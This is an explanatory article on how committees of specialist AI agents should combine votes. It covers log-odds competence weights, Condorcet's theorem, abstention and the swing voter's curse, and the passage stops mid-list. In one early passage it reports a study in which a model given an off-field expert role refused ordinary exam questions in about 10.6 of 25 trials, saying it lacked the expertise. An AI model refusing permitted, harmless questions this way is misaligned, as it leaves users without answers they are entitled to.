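# Competence weighting versus equal votes in committees of specialist AI agents

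## What are specialist AI agents voting on, and what does a vote's weight do?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to read, reason and write, and can also keep a memory, call software tools and work through a task in several steps. Developers now often put several agents on one task. When the agents disagree, the system needs a rule for reaching one decision. The simplest rule is a vote, in which each agent gives an answer and the system acts on the most common one. A specialist agent is more accurate in one field than in others. In a committee of specialists, one member will often be more likely than the rest to answer a question correctly, but a plain count gives every member's answer the same weight.

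The agents vote on questions of fact, such as whether a combination of drugs makes a prescription unsafe, whether a clause allows a tenant to leave early, or whether a change will break a program. Each question has a right answer, even if nobody knows it at the time of the vote, so a designer can judge a voting rule by how often it produces that answer. Equal votes in a political election are justified partly by the voters' rights, but in a committee of software agents they have to be justified on other grounds, such as accuracy, cost or resistance to manipulation.

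### Where a specialist's advantage comes from

An agent may be better than the others in one field because its developer trained the underlying model further on texts from that field (fine-tuning), or because it has documents or a tool that the others lack. It may also be a "specialist" only because its instructions (the prompt) describe it as one. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, draws a similar distinction between homogeneous and heterogeneous teams. In a homogeneous team, every agent runs on the same model and has much the same abilities and information, and only the role in the prompt varies. The members of a heterogeneous team differ in their models, their functions or the information available to them.

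Private information can create a real difference even among copies of one model. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) includes experiments with a team whose "extractor" agents share a model and a prompt but each hold a different paragraph of the source material. Only the extractor with the relevant paragraph can find the answer in it.

A role description takes much less work and is common. It can be a single line, such as "you are a world-class expert in physics". *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025), which covers work up to February 2025, found that designers nearly always wrote the agents' profiles by hand. Many systems mixed different families of models, but the review found none that had fine-tuned its agents to give each a distinct viewpoint.

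Giving a model an expert role may add nothing to what it knows. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 harder exam questions in engineering, law and chemistry, repeating each question 25 times under each role. On the science questions, no expert role reliably raised any model's accuracy, even when the role matched the question's field. On the exam questions, five of the six models gained nothing significant from any expert role. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did improve, for example by about nine percentage points with an "engineering expert" role. A role from the wrong field made Gemini 2.5 Flash less willing to vote, although it took away no knowledge; the model refused to answer in about 10.6 of every 25 trials, usually on the ground that it lacked the expertise.

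Giving an agent a procedure or a tool can help more than giving it a role. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) tested one model, GPT-4o-mini, in different roles on a set of data-science tasks. It scored the results by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses. On a WiFi dataset, the model scored 37.3 as a "data scientist", as an "engineer" and with no role. On a Yelp dataset, a procedure written by experts raised the score from about 42 to 96 or more, and the model reached 96 with the procedure and no role. A tool that described the data raised the WiFi score to between 62 and 79, depending on the role, but lowered the score on a third dataset from about 35 to between 19 and 33.

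Most of this evidence comes from older and smaller models. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes the earlier findings on role prompts as mixed, with some studies reporting better reasoning and better adaptation to a field. Still, a designer who has only role descriptions has no good reason to assume that the agents differ in competence.

In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) placed 48 agents in a network and had them judge medical statements over ten rounds, with each agent seeing a summary of its neighbours' opinions. Giving copies of one general model random professional labels barely changed how far the group moved towards agreement. Using models fine-tuned in medicine, chemistry, mathematics and other fields changed it a great deal, and some agents became lasting opinion leaders. However, the experiment measured agreement,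 and a group can agree on a wrong answer.

Training a model in a specialty also doesn't guarantee that it will be better at it. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a medically fine-tuned model, UltraMedical, with a general model from the same family on two tests of medical jargon. The medical model did worse on both and was more overconfident about medical terms. A designer who weighted votes by specialty would have given the worse model more weight on these questions.

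### Competence, votes and weights

Competence has to be measurable, so we define an agent's competence as the probability that it answers a given kind of question correctly. A specialist's domain is the set of questions on which the designer expects it to be more accurate than the other agents. An agent has one competence inside its domain and another outside it.

For example, a committee might have five agents, specializing in medicine, law, chemistry, software and finance, that answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 90% of the time in its own field and 60% of the time in the other four. If questions come equally often from all five fields, every agent is right 66% of the time overall, so overall accuracy doesn't distinguish them. But on any one question, the agent that specializes in its field is far more accurate than the other four, though they are still right more often than wrong.

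Under an equal vote, every agent's vote counts the same. The system sends each agent a prompt with the candidate answers and records its choice. *MALLM* (2025), a software framework for discussions among agents, includes one prompt that lets an agent approve as many answers as it likes and another that asks it to divide ten points among them. The points let an agent show how strongly it prefers an answer, but all votes still have equal weight because every agent gets the same ten points.

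A competence weight is a number that makes an agent's vote count for more or less according to its estimated competence. The rule adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the larger total. With yes written as +1 and no as −1, the committee's decision is the sign of

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where xᵢ is agent i's vote and wᵢ its weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names two usual sources for the weights: the agent's own stated confidence and its accuracy in the past. Stated confidence is useful only with calibration, that is, if answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

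On a yes-or-no question, the exact weights matter only through which coalitions they allow to win, so a small increase in one agent's weight may not change any outcome. Suppose four agents have a weight of 1 each and a specialist has a weight of w. Under equal votes, the specialist needs two allies to win. If w is 1.5, it still needs two, because with one ally it has only 2.5 against 3, and every possible vote comes out as it would with equal weights. Once w passes 2, one ally is enough, and once w passes 4, the specialist wins even if all the others oppose it. At exactly 2 or 4, ties are possible and need a separate rule. The best choice of w depends on how far the specialist's competence exceeds that of the other agents.

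An agent that abstains declines to vote on a question, so its weight on that question is zero. If the four non-medical agents abstain on a medical question, the medical agent decides alone, as it does when w is above 4. A designer can fix the weights in advance, while the decision to abstain may come from the agent itself, as with the refusals that Basil and colleagues saw.

### Votes on answers and averages of probabilities

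A vote keeps only the answer that each agent favours. An agent that is 51% sure of "yes" and an agent that is 99% sure cast the same vote. The alternative is to ask every agent for a probability and combine the probabilities. The usual way is a weighted average, which *From Debate to Decision* (2026) applies to groups of language models:

P(y) = w₁π₁(y) + w₂π₂(y) + … + w_Nπ_N(y).

Here πᵢ(y) is the probability agent i assigns to answer y, and the weights add up to 1. With N agents and equal weights, each weight is 1/N.

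Suppose three agents put the probability of "yes" at 95%, 45% and 45%. The committee answers "no" by majority vote, two to one. The plain average is about 62%, so under averaging the committee answers "yes". The agent with strong evidence outweighs the two that were close to guessing, even though all three have equal weights. An average also reflects small changes in an agent's probability, which a vote does not. If an agent with a weight of 0.2 raises its probability by ten points, the group's probability rises by two points.

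*Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives a formal account of how voting, and debate too, can lose information that the agents' full probabilities contain. It studies a rule that multiplies the agents' probabilities instead of averaging them. In the example above, multiplying gives about 93% for "yes" if "yes" and "no" were equally likely at the start and the three agents drew on independent evidence. Multiplying treats every agent's evidence as new and reliable, so good probabilities improve the result more than they would in an average, and bad ones harm it more.

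Whether either method beats a vote depends on the confidence values it uses. A language model can state its confidence in words, or the system can read the probability that the model assigns to each answer option as the next piece of text. Savcisens and colleagues used these probabilities, which they describe as uncalibrated. A confident but poorly calibrated agent can pull an average far in the wrong direction, whereas an equal vote counts it only once.

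### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for counting votes on questions of fact comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose also that every voter is right with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, so that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Then a majority of a larger committee is right more often than a majority of a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the committee grows. (Committees here have an odd number of members, to avoid ties.)

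If three agents are each independently right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6%. With five such agents, it rises to 94.2%.

Two voters added to a committee of odd size can change the result only if the existing vote was decided by a margin of one. In such votes, the correct side has lost with probability 1 − p and won with probability p. The new voters reverse a wrong result if both are correct, which has probability (1 − p)p², and reverse a right result if both are mistaken, which has probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger whenever p is above one half, so the gain continues as the committee grows.

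How much majority voting helps depends on the assumptions. If three independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 64.8% of the time. At 40% each, the majority's accuracy falls to 35.2%, because voting amplifies error when agents are right less than half the time. Independence is doubtful for language models. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that their errors often coincide because of shared training data. The five-agent committee assumes independence for now, but its members differ in competence. Adding voters to such a committee doesn't automatically improve the result, because weak newcomers can outvote a strong member.

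### How AI systems have usually decided

Designers of multi-agent systems long gave the voting rule little attention. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) surveyed 52 systems in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*. Most commonly, a single agent, called a leader, judge, commander, planner or similar, made the decision, often after hearing from the others. The second most common method was plurality voting, in which the answer with the most votes wins; Zhao and colleagues count absolute majorities and unanimity as variants of it. One system chose the option that maximised an externally set payoff, and some had no rule for group decisions or did not specify one.

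Giving one agent the whole decision is the extreme case of unequal weights, except that this agent can read the others' answers first, so its decision depends on them. Zhao and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-4 scored 75.6% answering alone, 82.1% as a decider that saw the other agents' votes, and 70.9% when the experimenters replaced those votes with random ones. Ordinary vote counting also scored roughly 82%, without relying on a single agent that could be misled. The gain from voting varied greatly between models, though, and was about a tenth of a percentage point for Qwen-1.5-110B.

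Tillmann's review a year later found much the same methods in use: majority voting, a judge, or discussion until nobody objects. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) had compared these three methods directly and found that consensus did better on knowledge tasks, while voting and judges did better on logic tasks. The newer survey by Qi and colleagues classifies systems by whether one coordinator, the agents themselves or a mixture of the two has authority over decisions. It does not recount the voting rules, so the 2024 figures describe an early stage of the field.

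Zhao and colleagues and Tillmann also cite Arrow's 1951 theorem on the limits of every method for turning individual rankings into a group ranking. Tillmann concludes that no optimal way of deciding exists. That is too pessimistic for the committees discussed here, because the theorem concerns preferences among three or more options, while a yes-or-no question of fact has two options and a correct answer that doesn't depend on the votes.

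Weighted votes appeared in this literature, mostly in a simple form. Tillmann describes a system by Chen and colleagues in which each agent states its confidence along with its answer, and the system adds up the confidences for each answer. One version first corrects for the models' general overconfidence. The weight comes from the agent's own report, which need not match how often it has been right in the field of the question.

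## Which weights would be best if every agent's competence were known?

If a designer knew every agent's competence exactly, the agents' stated confidence would not be needed to set the weights. On a yes-or-no question, under assumptions set out below, the best weight for an agent of competence p is

w = ln(p/(1−p)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction p/(1−p) is the odds that the agent is right. An agent that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and its log-odds weight is ln 9, or 2.197.

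Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in 1982, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. Their opening example is a committee of human specialists, made up of the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. Shapley and Grofman give the same rule in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). Shapley had proved it independently in 1979. He and Grofman later learned that the mathematics was already known in pattern recognition and automata theory, where nobody had applied it to group decisions.

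### Deriving the weight from Bayes' rule

Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right before anyone votes, so the odds of "yes" are 1 to 1. An agent of competence p votes "yes" with probability p if "yes" is right, and with probability 1 − p if "no" is right. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" vote multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, so they become p/(1−p). A "yes" from a 90% agent multiplies the odds by 9, and a "no" divides them by 9.

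If the agents' errors are independent, each further vote multiplies or divides the odds in the same way:

odds of "yes" = (product of p/(1−p) over the agents voting "yes") ÷ (product of p/(1−p) over the agents voting "no").

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. With xᵢ equal to +1 for a "yes" and −1 for a "no",

ln(odds of "yes") = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Nx_N, with wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)).

"Yes" is the more probable answer when the sum is positive, and "no" when it is negative. A committee that follows the sign therefore picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes, and no rule that uses only the votes can be right more often. This rule is a weighted vote of the kind described earlier, with weights set by the agents' competence.

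Berend and Kontorovich (2018) prove the same result in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* by looking at how a committee can split. When it splits into two camps, either camp could be the right one. A rule that treats "yes" and "no" alike must choose the same camp in both cases, so it will be right in one and wrong in the other. With log-odds weights, the rule chooses the camp that is more likely to be right.

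The derivation needs three assumptions: the two answers are equally likely in advance, the agents' errors are independent, and each agent is as accurate when the answer is "yes" as when it is "no". The designer can drop the first and third by adjusting the formula, but the independence assumption is much harder to drop.

### The five-agent committee

On a medical question, one agent in the committee of five is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time. The medical agent's weight is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. Each of the others has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, for a combined 1.622. The medical agent outweighs the other four even when they all oppose it, so the best rule is to let it decide, which makes the committee right 90% of the time.

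Under equal votes, the committee needs three correct answers. If the medical agent is right, at least two of the four outsiders must also be right, which has probability 0.8208. If it is wrong, at least three of them must be right, which has probability 0.4752. The committee's accuracy is

0.9 × 0.8208 + 0.1 × 0.4752 = 0.786,

or 78.6%. Equal voting more than doubles the error rate, from 10% to 21.4%, although every agent that it adds to the decision is right more often than wrong.

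The decision is closest when all four outsiders vote against the specialist. The specialist is right and all four are wrong on 0.9 × 0.4⁴ = 2.30% of questions, while the specialist is wrong and all four are right on 0.1 × 0.6⁴ = 1.30%. The specialist is therefore right in 64% of these splits, far below its usual 90%. The outsiders' votes carry information, but not enough to change the decision.

With each outsider's weight set to 1, the log-odds rule gives the specialist a weight of 5.42. As before, any value above 4 produces the same decisions:

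| Specialist's weight (each outsider = 1) | When the specialist's answer wins | Committee's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | With at least two allies | 78.6% |
| Between 2 and 4 | With at least one ally | 89.0% |
| Above 4 | Always | 90.0% |

Most of the gain comes from raising the weight above 2. Setting it at 3, well below the ideal, loses only one percentage point.

The designer needs to base the weights on each agent's competence in the field of the question. All five agents have the same overall accuracy, so weights based on that would be equal, and the committee's accuracy would fall back to 78.6%.

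A larger group of outsiders can overrule the specialist. Five outsiders have a combined weight of 2.027, below the specialist's 2.197, but six have 2.433. In a committee of one specialist and six outsiders, the best rule is therefore to follow the specialist unless all six oppose it. This raises accuracy only from 90% to about 90.1%, because all six rarely oppose the specialist and are often wrong when they do. Without a specialist, a majority vote would need about 40 independent outsiders to reach 90%.

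### When one agent should decide and when majority voting is best

With two equally likely answers, one agent should decide alone if its weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others. The equivalent condition in odds is

p₁/(1−p₁) > [p₂/(1−p₂)] × [p₃/(1−p₃)] × … × [p_N/(1−p_N)],

where agent 1 is the most competent and the others are all better than chance. In the five-agent committee, the left side is 9 and the right side is 1.5⁴, or about 5.06. The specialist would keep the sole decision as long as its competence stayed above 83.5%. It would lose it if the outsiders' competence rose from 60% to 64%, since the four of them together would then outweigh it.

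At the other extreme, if all the agents are equally competent and better than chance, they get the same weight, and a simple majority is the best rule. This goes further than Condorcet's theorem, which doesn't compare majority voting with other rules. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) derives the equal-competence result directly from Bayes' rule.

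Majority voting can also be best when competences differ a little. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three voters who are right 65%, 60% and 70% of the time. Any two of them together outweigh the third, so a simple majority is optimal and is right 71.9% of the time. If the first voter's competence falls to 55%, the 70% voter outweighs the other two and should decide alone, since a majority vote would then be right only 67.3% of the time.

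Between these extremes, the best rule may ignore some members and count the rest equally. Suppose three agents are right 80% of the time and two are right 55% of the time. Each of the better agents has a weight of 1.386, and each of the weaker ones has a weight of 0.201. The weaker agents' combined weight of 0.401 cannot overturn a majority of the better three. That majority is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 84.7% for an equal vote among all five.

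In other committees, weak members improve the group's accuracy by breaking ties between stronger ones. Shapley and Grofman consider five voters, two of them right 90% of the time and three right 60% of the time. The five-agent committee would have these accuracies on medical questions if a second medical agent replaced one of the outsiders. The best rule follows the two experts when they agree. When they disagree, their votes cancel and the majority of the other three decides. This rule is right 92.7% of the time, against 90% for one expert alone and 87.7% for an equal vote.

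An agent's log-odds weight depends only on its own competence, so the designer doesn't have to recalculate it when other agents join or leave. However, the agent's influence depends on who else is on the committee. A medical agent with a weight of 2.197 decides every vote when the other members are four outsiders, but it needs support when a second medical agent opposes it.

### Why accuracy itself is a poor weight

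A designer might use each agent's accuracy as its weight, 0.9 for the specialist and 0.6 for each outsider. The specialist's vote would then count 1.5 times as much as an outsider's. Because that ratio is below 2, the committee would decide exactly as it does under equal votes, and its accuracy would stay at 78.6%.

An agent that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions is right 50% of the time, so weighting by accuracy gives its vote a weight of 0.5 even though the vote carries no information. Most of an outsider's 0.6 likewise reflects accuracy that a coin toss would match. Adding up the agents' stated confidences, as some language-model systems do, has the same flaw even when the confidences are perfectly calibrated.

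Subtracting one half removes this credit, giving the specialist 0.4 and each outsider 0.1. The specialist now ties with four united outsiders, and if a coin toss breaks the tie, the committee is right 89.5% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich point out that such weights approximate the log-odds weights when competence is close to one half. The approximation gets worse as competence rises, as the table shows (the middle column is multiplied by 4 to put it on the same scale):

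| Competence p | 4 × (p − ½) | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 1.96 | 4.60 |

Raising an agent's accuracy from 90% to 99% cuts its errors from one in ten to one in a hundred. Its log-odds weight more than doubles, while its weight based on p − ½ rises by less than a quarter. Under p − ½ weights, six non-specialists with 60% accuracy could overrule an agent that was never wrong. Berend and Kontorovich find that this rule can't exploit a single highly competent expert as the optimal rule does. They consider it for cases where the designer has only a few test results for each agent, which can make log-odds weights unstable.

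### Agents that do worse than chance

The log-odds weight is zero for an agent that is right 50% of the time and negative for one that is right less often. An agent that is right 10% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) observes that a negative weight amounts to reversing the agent's vote. On a yes-or-no question, an agent that is wrong 90% of the time is therefore as useful as one that is right 90% of the time, provided the designer knows its error rate.

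Leaving such an agent out would waste the information in its votes. If the medical agent were right only 10% of the time, reversing its vote would still give the committee 90% accuracy. Without it, a majority vote of the four outsiders, with ties broken by coin toss, would be right only 64.8% of the time. However, reversing votes is risky if the agent is not reliably wrong. If an agent is right 60% of the time, its reversed vote is right only 40% of the time, so a designer with weak evidence that an agent is usually wrong would do better to set its weight to zero.

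### When one answer is more likely or one error costs more

Most combinations of drugs are safe, and missing a dangerous one is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, extend the rule to such cases. The committee should answer "yes" if

w₁x₁ + … + w_Nx_N + ln(P(yes)/P(no)) + ln(cost of a false "no"/cost of a false "yes") > 0.

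P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities of the two answers before the vote. The agents' weights stay the same. The two new terms work like extra votes cast before the agents vote, and they change how much support an answer needs to win.

Suppose the committee must decide whether a combination is unsafe, and 5% of the combinations it sees are. The prior term is ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.944. If both errors are equally bad, the medical agent's "yes" is no longer enough. At least three of the four outsiders must also vote "yes", which brings the weighted total to 2.197 + 0.811 = 3.008. So the outsiders can affect the decision even on a question that the specialist would decide alone at even odds.

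If missing an unsafe combination is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost term is ln 19 = 2.944. This exactly cancels the prior term, so the medical agent again decides alone.

The prior can also be so strong that the votes should never change the decision. If only 1% of combinations are unsafe and both errors are equally serious, five "yes" votes raise the probability that a combination is unsafe to only about 32%. Nitzan and Paroush show that in this case the best decision ignores all the experts. The committee would always answer "no" and be right 99% of the time, but it would never catch an unsafe combination. Maximising accuracy is therefore a poor goal when the rarer error is the more serious one, and the designer has to quantify how serious each error is.

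For agents of equal competence, the extra terms raise or lower the number of votes needed for a "yes". Suppose five agents are each right 80% of the time, the answers are equally likely, and a false "yes" costs ten times as much as a false "no". A vote of three to two for "yes" contributes 1.386, less than the ln 10 = 2.303 needed to offset the cost. A vote of four to one contributes 4.159, so the committee should require four votes for "yes".

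Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested voting thresholds based on the costs of errors, using 174,384 votes by 28 language models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai measured each model's approval rates on half of the items and used them to choose how many approvals a committee should require. On the other half, a cost-based threshold that treated errors as independent reduced the average loss from 60.25 under simple majority to 52.50 on their scale. Every model's vote still counted equally, so the improvement of about 13% came only from changing the threshold.

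### Different rates of false "yes" and false "no"

A single competence figure can hide a tendency to say "yes" or "no" too often. Nitzan and Paroush begin with a separate accuracy for each right answer but then assume that the two are equal. Without that assumption, the same use of Bayes' rule gives each agent two weights. Let a be the probability that the agent says "yes" when "yes" is right, and b the probability that it says "no" when "no" is right. Then

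- a "yes" vote adds ln(a/(1−b)) to the total
- a "no" vote subtracts ln(b/(1−a)) from it.

If a and b both equal p, each of these is the ordinary log-odds weight.

Suppose the medical agent recognises 98% of unsafe combinations but also flags 18% of safe ones. It is still right 90% of the time if safe and unsafe cases are equally common. Its "yes" has a weight of ln(0.98/0.18) = 1.69 and its "no" a weight of ln(0.82/0.02) = 3.71. The "no" is strong evidence of safety because the agent rarely misses a danger, while the "yes" is weaker evidence because many of its warnings are false alarms. Its "yes" now only just outweighs four opposing outsiders whose weights total 1.62.

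An agent that has learned that unsafe combinations are rare may lean towards "no" when unsure, which lowers a and raises b. If the designer used one competence figure for both answers and then added the prior term, the committee would answer "yes" too rarely. Using two separate rates avoids this because the weights already account for the agent's tendency.

### Questions with more than two answers

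Many questions have several possible answers, such as a choice among four diagnoses. *Optimal decision rules for fixed-size committees in polychotomous choice situations* (2001) had already extended the theory beyond two options. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive a simple form for language models. With K options and an agent of accuracy x, the best weight is

w = ln((K−1)x/(1−x)).

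The derivation assumes that an agent's errors fall equally on the K − 1 wrong options, so an agent that is right with probability x picks each wrong option with probability (1−x)/(K−1). Dividing x by this gives (K−1)x/(1−x), the factor by which the agent's vote favours its chosen answer over any other. The agent's weight is the logarithm of this factor, which with two options is the ordinary log-odds weight. The committee adds up the weights behind each option and picks the option with the largest total.

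Ai and colleagues shuffle the options at random so that, on average, errors spread evenly over the labels A, B, C and D. Shuffling corrects for an agent's tendency to choose A, but it can't prevent several agents from choosing the same plausible wrong answer. The basic result rules out such shared errors by assuming that the agents' errors are independent.

With more options, agreement is stronger evidence, because independent agents that are wrong will often choose different wrong answers. If the five-agent committee faces four options and keeps the same accuracies, the specialist's weight rises to ln 27 = 3.296 and each outsider's to ln 4.5 = 1.504. Three outsiders who agree on a different answer now have a combined weight of 4.512, enough to overrule the specialist unless the fourth sides with the specialist. The best rule is right about 92.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the specialist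 alone.

Letting one expert decide is correspondingly harder to justify. Ai and colleagues show that the optimal rule is strictly more accurate than any single agent unless that agent's weight at least equals the sum of the others' weights. With four options and four outsiders who are each 60% accurate, the specialist would have to be about 99.3% accurate to reach that weight, compared with 83.5% on a yes-or-no question.

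The accuracy below which an agent's weight becomes negative also depends on the number of options. Random guessing among K options is right with probability 1/K, so an agent with 40% accuracy gets a negative weight on a yes-or-no question but a positive one, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when there are four options. Ai and colleagues suggest excluding agents that do worse than guessing. The rule in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) instead counts their votes against the answers they choose. With four options, this is less useful than on a yes-or-no question, because knowing that one option is probably wrong still leaves three. The rule also replaces the fixed K with the number of different answers the agents gave, so it can handle questions without a set list of options.

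All these formulas treat an agent as equally accurate on every question in a domain, although some questions are harder than others. Even agents that work separately tend to get the same questions right, because they all do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. Ai and colleagues prove that the log-odds rule remains optimal if difficulty multiplies every agent's weight by the same factor. If a hard yes-or-no question halves all the weights in the five-agent committee, the specialist's accuracy falls to 75% and the outsiders' to about 55%, but the specialist still outweighs the other four combined. The result doesn't cover a question that is unusually hard for the specialist alone.

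## Should a specialist vote on questions outside its domain?

Under the log-odds rule, a designer never has to stop a specialist from voting outside its domain. The rule gives a weak vote a small weight, so that vote can change the decision only when the votes on its side are together stronger evidence than the votes against it. If the weights are right, adding an informative agent can't lower the committee's accuracy, whereas with equal votes it can.

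When the specialist is right 90% of the time, the best weights let it decide alone, so the outsiders' votes change nothing. Suppose instead that it is right 80% of the time in its own field. Its weight is then 1.386 and the four outsiders have 1.622 between them, so they overrule it when all four disagree with it. The committee is right with probability

0.8 × (1 − 0.4⁴) + 0.2 × 0.6⁴ = 0.805.

That is 80.5%, half a point better than the specialist alone. If the same five votes count equally, accuracy falls to 75.2%.

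When four outsiders are each right 60% of the time, the specialist should decide alone if it is right more than 83.5% of the time. Between 72.6% and 83.5%, a weighted vote is more accurate than the specialist alone but an equal vote is less accurate, so the outsiders should vote only if the designer can weight the votes. Below 72.6%, even an equal vote is more accurate than the specialist alone.

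Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, call the weighted rule "first best" and point out that it can't be anonymous, because it depends on who cast each vote. Abstention uses the same information more crudely, since it allows an agent only a weight of zero or one.

### The swing voter's curse

*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) showed that a less informed voter can do better by abstaining, even when voting costs nothing and everyone wants the same result. A vote matters only when it changes the outcome, so a voter should ask what must be true in those cases. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder for an oil lease is usually the company that most overestimated the oil, so a careful company bids less than its own estimate suggests.

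Feddersen and Pesendorfer give the example of an election between the status quo and a new policy. Every voter prefers the new policy if it is cheap and the status quo if it is expensive. At least one voter knows the cost, and the others think there is a 90% chance that the policy is expensive.

If all the uninformed voters back the status quo, one of them can affect the result only when somebody else has voted for the policy. Only informed voters would do that, and only when they know it is cheap. So whenever an uninformed vote counts, the status quo is the wrong choice. If the uninformed voters all switched to the policy, each would, by the same reasoning, do better to switch back. By abstaining, they leave the decision to someone who knows the cost.

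The same thing happens in the five-agent committee with its 90% medical agent. If three outsiders abstain and the fourth votes, the fourth can change the result only by disagreeing with the specialist, which creates a tie. They disagree on 42% of questions, and the specialist is right on 86% of those. Settling the ties by coin toss lowers accuracy on those questions to 50%, and the committee's overall accuracy drops from 90% to 75%.

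| Outsiders who vote | Accuracy under equal votes, ties broken by coin toss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 1 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 79.2% |
| 3 | 75.6% |
| 4 | 78.6% |

The committee does best when all four outsiders abstain, but if only one abstains, accuracy falls from 78.6% with all four voting to 75.6%. A designer who relies on abstention therefore has to apply it to all the outsiders together. Letting the specialist break ties would also help, since a single outsider could then do no damage.

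In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, informed voters are certain and uninformed voters know only what everyone knows. A specialist that is right 60% of the time outside its domain falls between the two, because it has some evidence of its own. *Aggregating Information by Voting* models this case by letting expertise vary from voter to voter. Every citizen has some evidence for one of two policies, yet many abstain because better-informed citizens are more likely to vote for the better policy.

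### How people vote when an expert is present

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested the theory in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009). They varied how much the voters knew, how likely each answer was in advance, and how many partisans always voted for one side. Their subjects adjusted for the curse, though not completely. Turnout, winning margins and the quality of decisions came close to the theory's predictions. *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (2008) reports very similar results in committees three times as large, with slightly more irrational voting.

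In these experiments, the best-informed voters knew the answer for certain. In *Let the Experts Decide?* (working paper 2008, journal version 2011), Morton and Tyran studied experts who could be wrong. They put 141 people in Copenhagen into fixed groups of three. In each round, the computer hid a prize in a red or a blue box and gave each person a hint. Members saw only their own hint but knew how reliable all three were. They then voted for red or blue, or abstained, and a random draw settled ties. Each member gained 30 points if the group was right and lost 70 if it was wrong.

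With one expert of accuracy p and two others of accuracy q, a majority of all three is right with probability 2pq(1−q) + q². This is greater than p, the expert's accuracy alone, when

q²/(1 − 2q(1−q)) > p.

For three voters, this is the same threshold that log-odds weights give. If the other two are each right 65% of the time, the expert should decide alone once its accuracy exceeds 77.5%. If they are each right 79% of the time, its accuracy would need to exceed 93.4%.

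Morton and Tyran tested one case in which the group does better if its less informed members abstain and one in which it does better if everyone votes. In the first, the expert's hints were 90% reliable and the others' 65%, so the group would be right 90% of the time if only the expert voted and 83% if everyone did. The less informed members abstained 91.7% of the time. In the second, the expert's hints were 83% reliable and the others' 79%, so the group would be right 83% of the time if only the expert voted and 90% if everyone did. The less informed members still abstained 41.6% of the time.

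Being less informed than another member seems to have influenced people's decisions to abstain more than the size of the gap did. When all three members had hints that were 79% accurate, they abstained only 6% of the time. When the other two members' hints were 83% accurate, the third member abstained 31.8% of the time, even though that vote could only break ties between the other two and would raise the group's accuracy from 83% to 91%.

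Groups also had trouble coordinating. In the 83%/79% case, everyone followed their own hint in 40.9% of decisions, and only the expert voted in 29.6%. In most of the rest, one of the two less informed members voted and the other abstained, which gives the lowest expected accuracy, 81%. These groups were right about 84% of the time, out of a possible 90%. With the larger gap in reliability, groups were right 87% of the time, also out of a possible 90%.

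A designer can avoid the coordination problem by setting the rule for every agent in advance. The subjects' other mistake, deferring to an expert who was only slightly better, is easier to repeat in software, because a rule such as "only the specialist votes" applies no matter how good the outsiders are.

### Predictors that vote only on their own questions

Freund, Schapire, Singer and Warmuth (1997), in *Using and Combining Predictors That Specialize*, made abstention part of the method for learning weights. Questions arrive one at a time. On each question, some of the predictors are "awake" and give a probability, while the others are "asleep" and give nothing. One version of their algorithm works as follows:

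1. Give every predictor the same starting weight.
2. On each question, take the weighted average of the probabilities from the predictors that are awake, after rescaling their weights to add up to 1.
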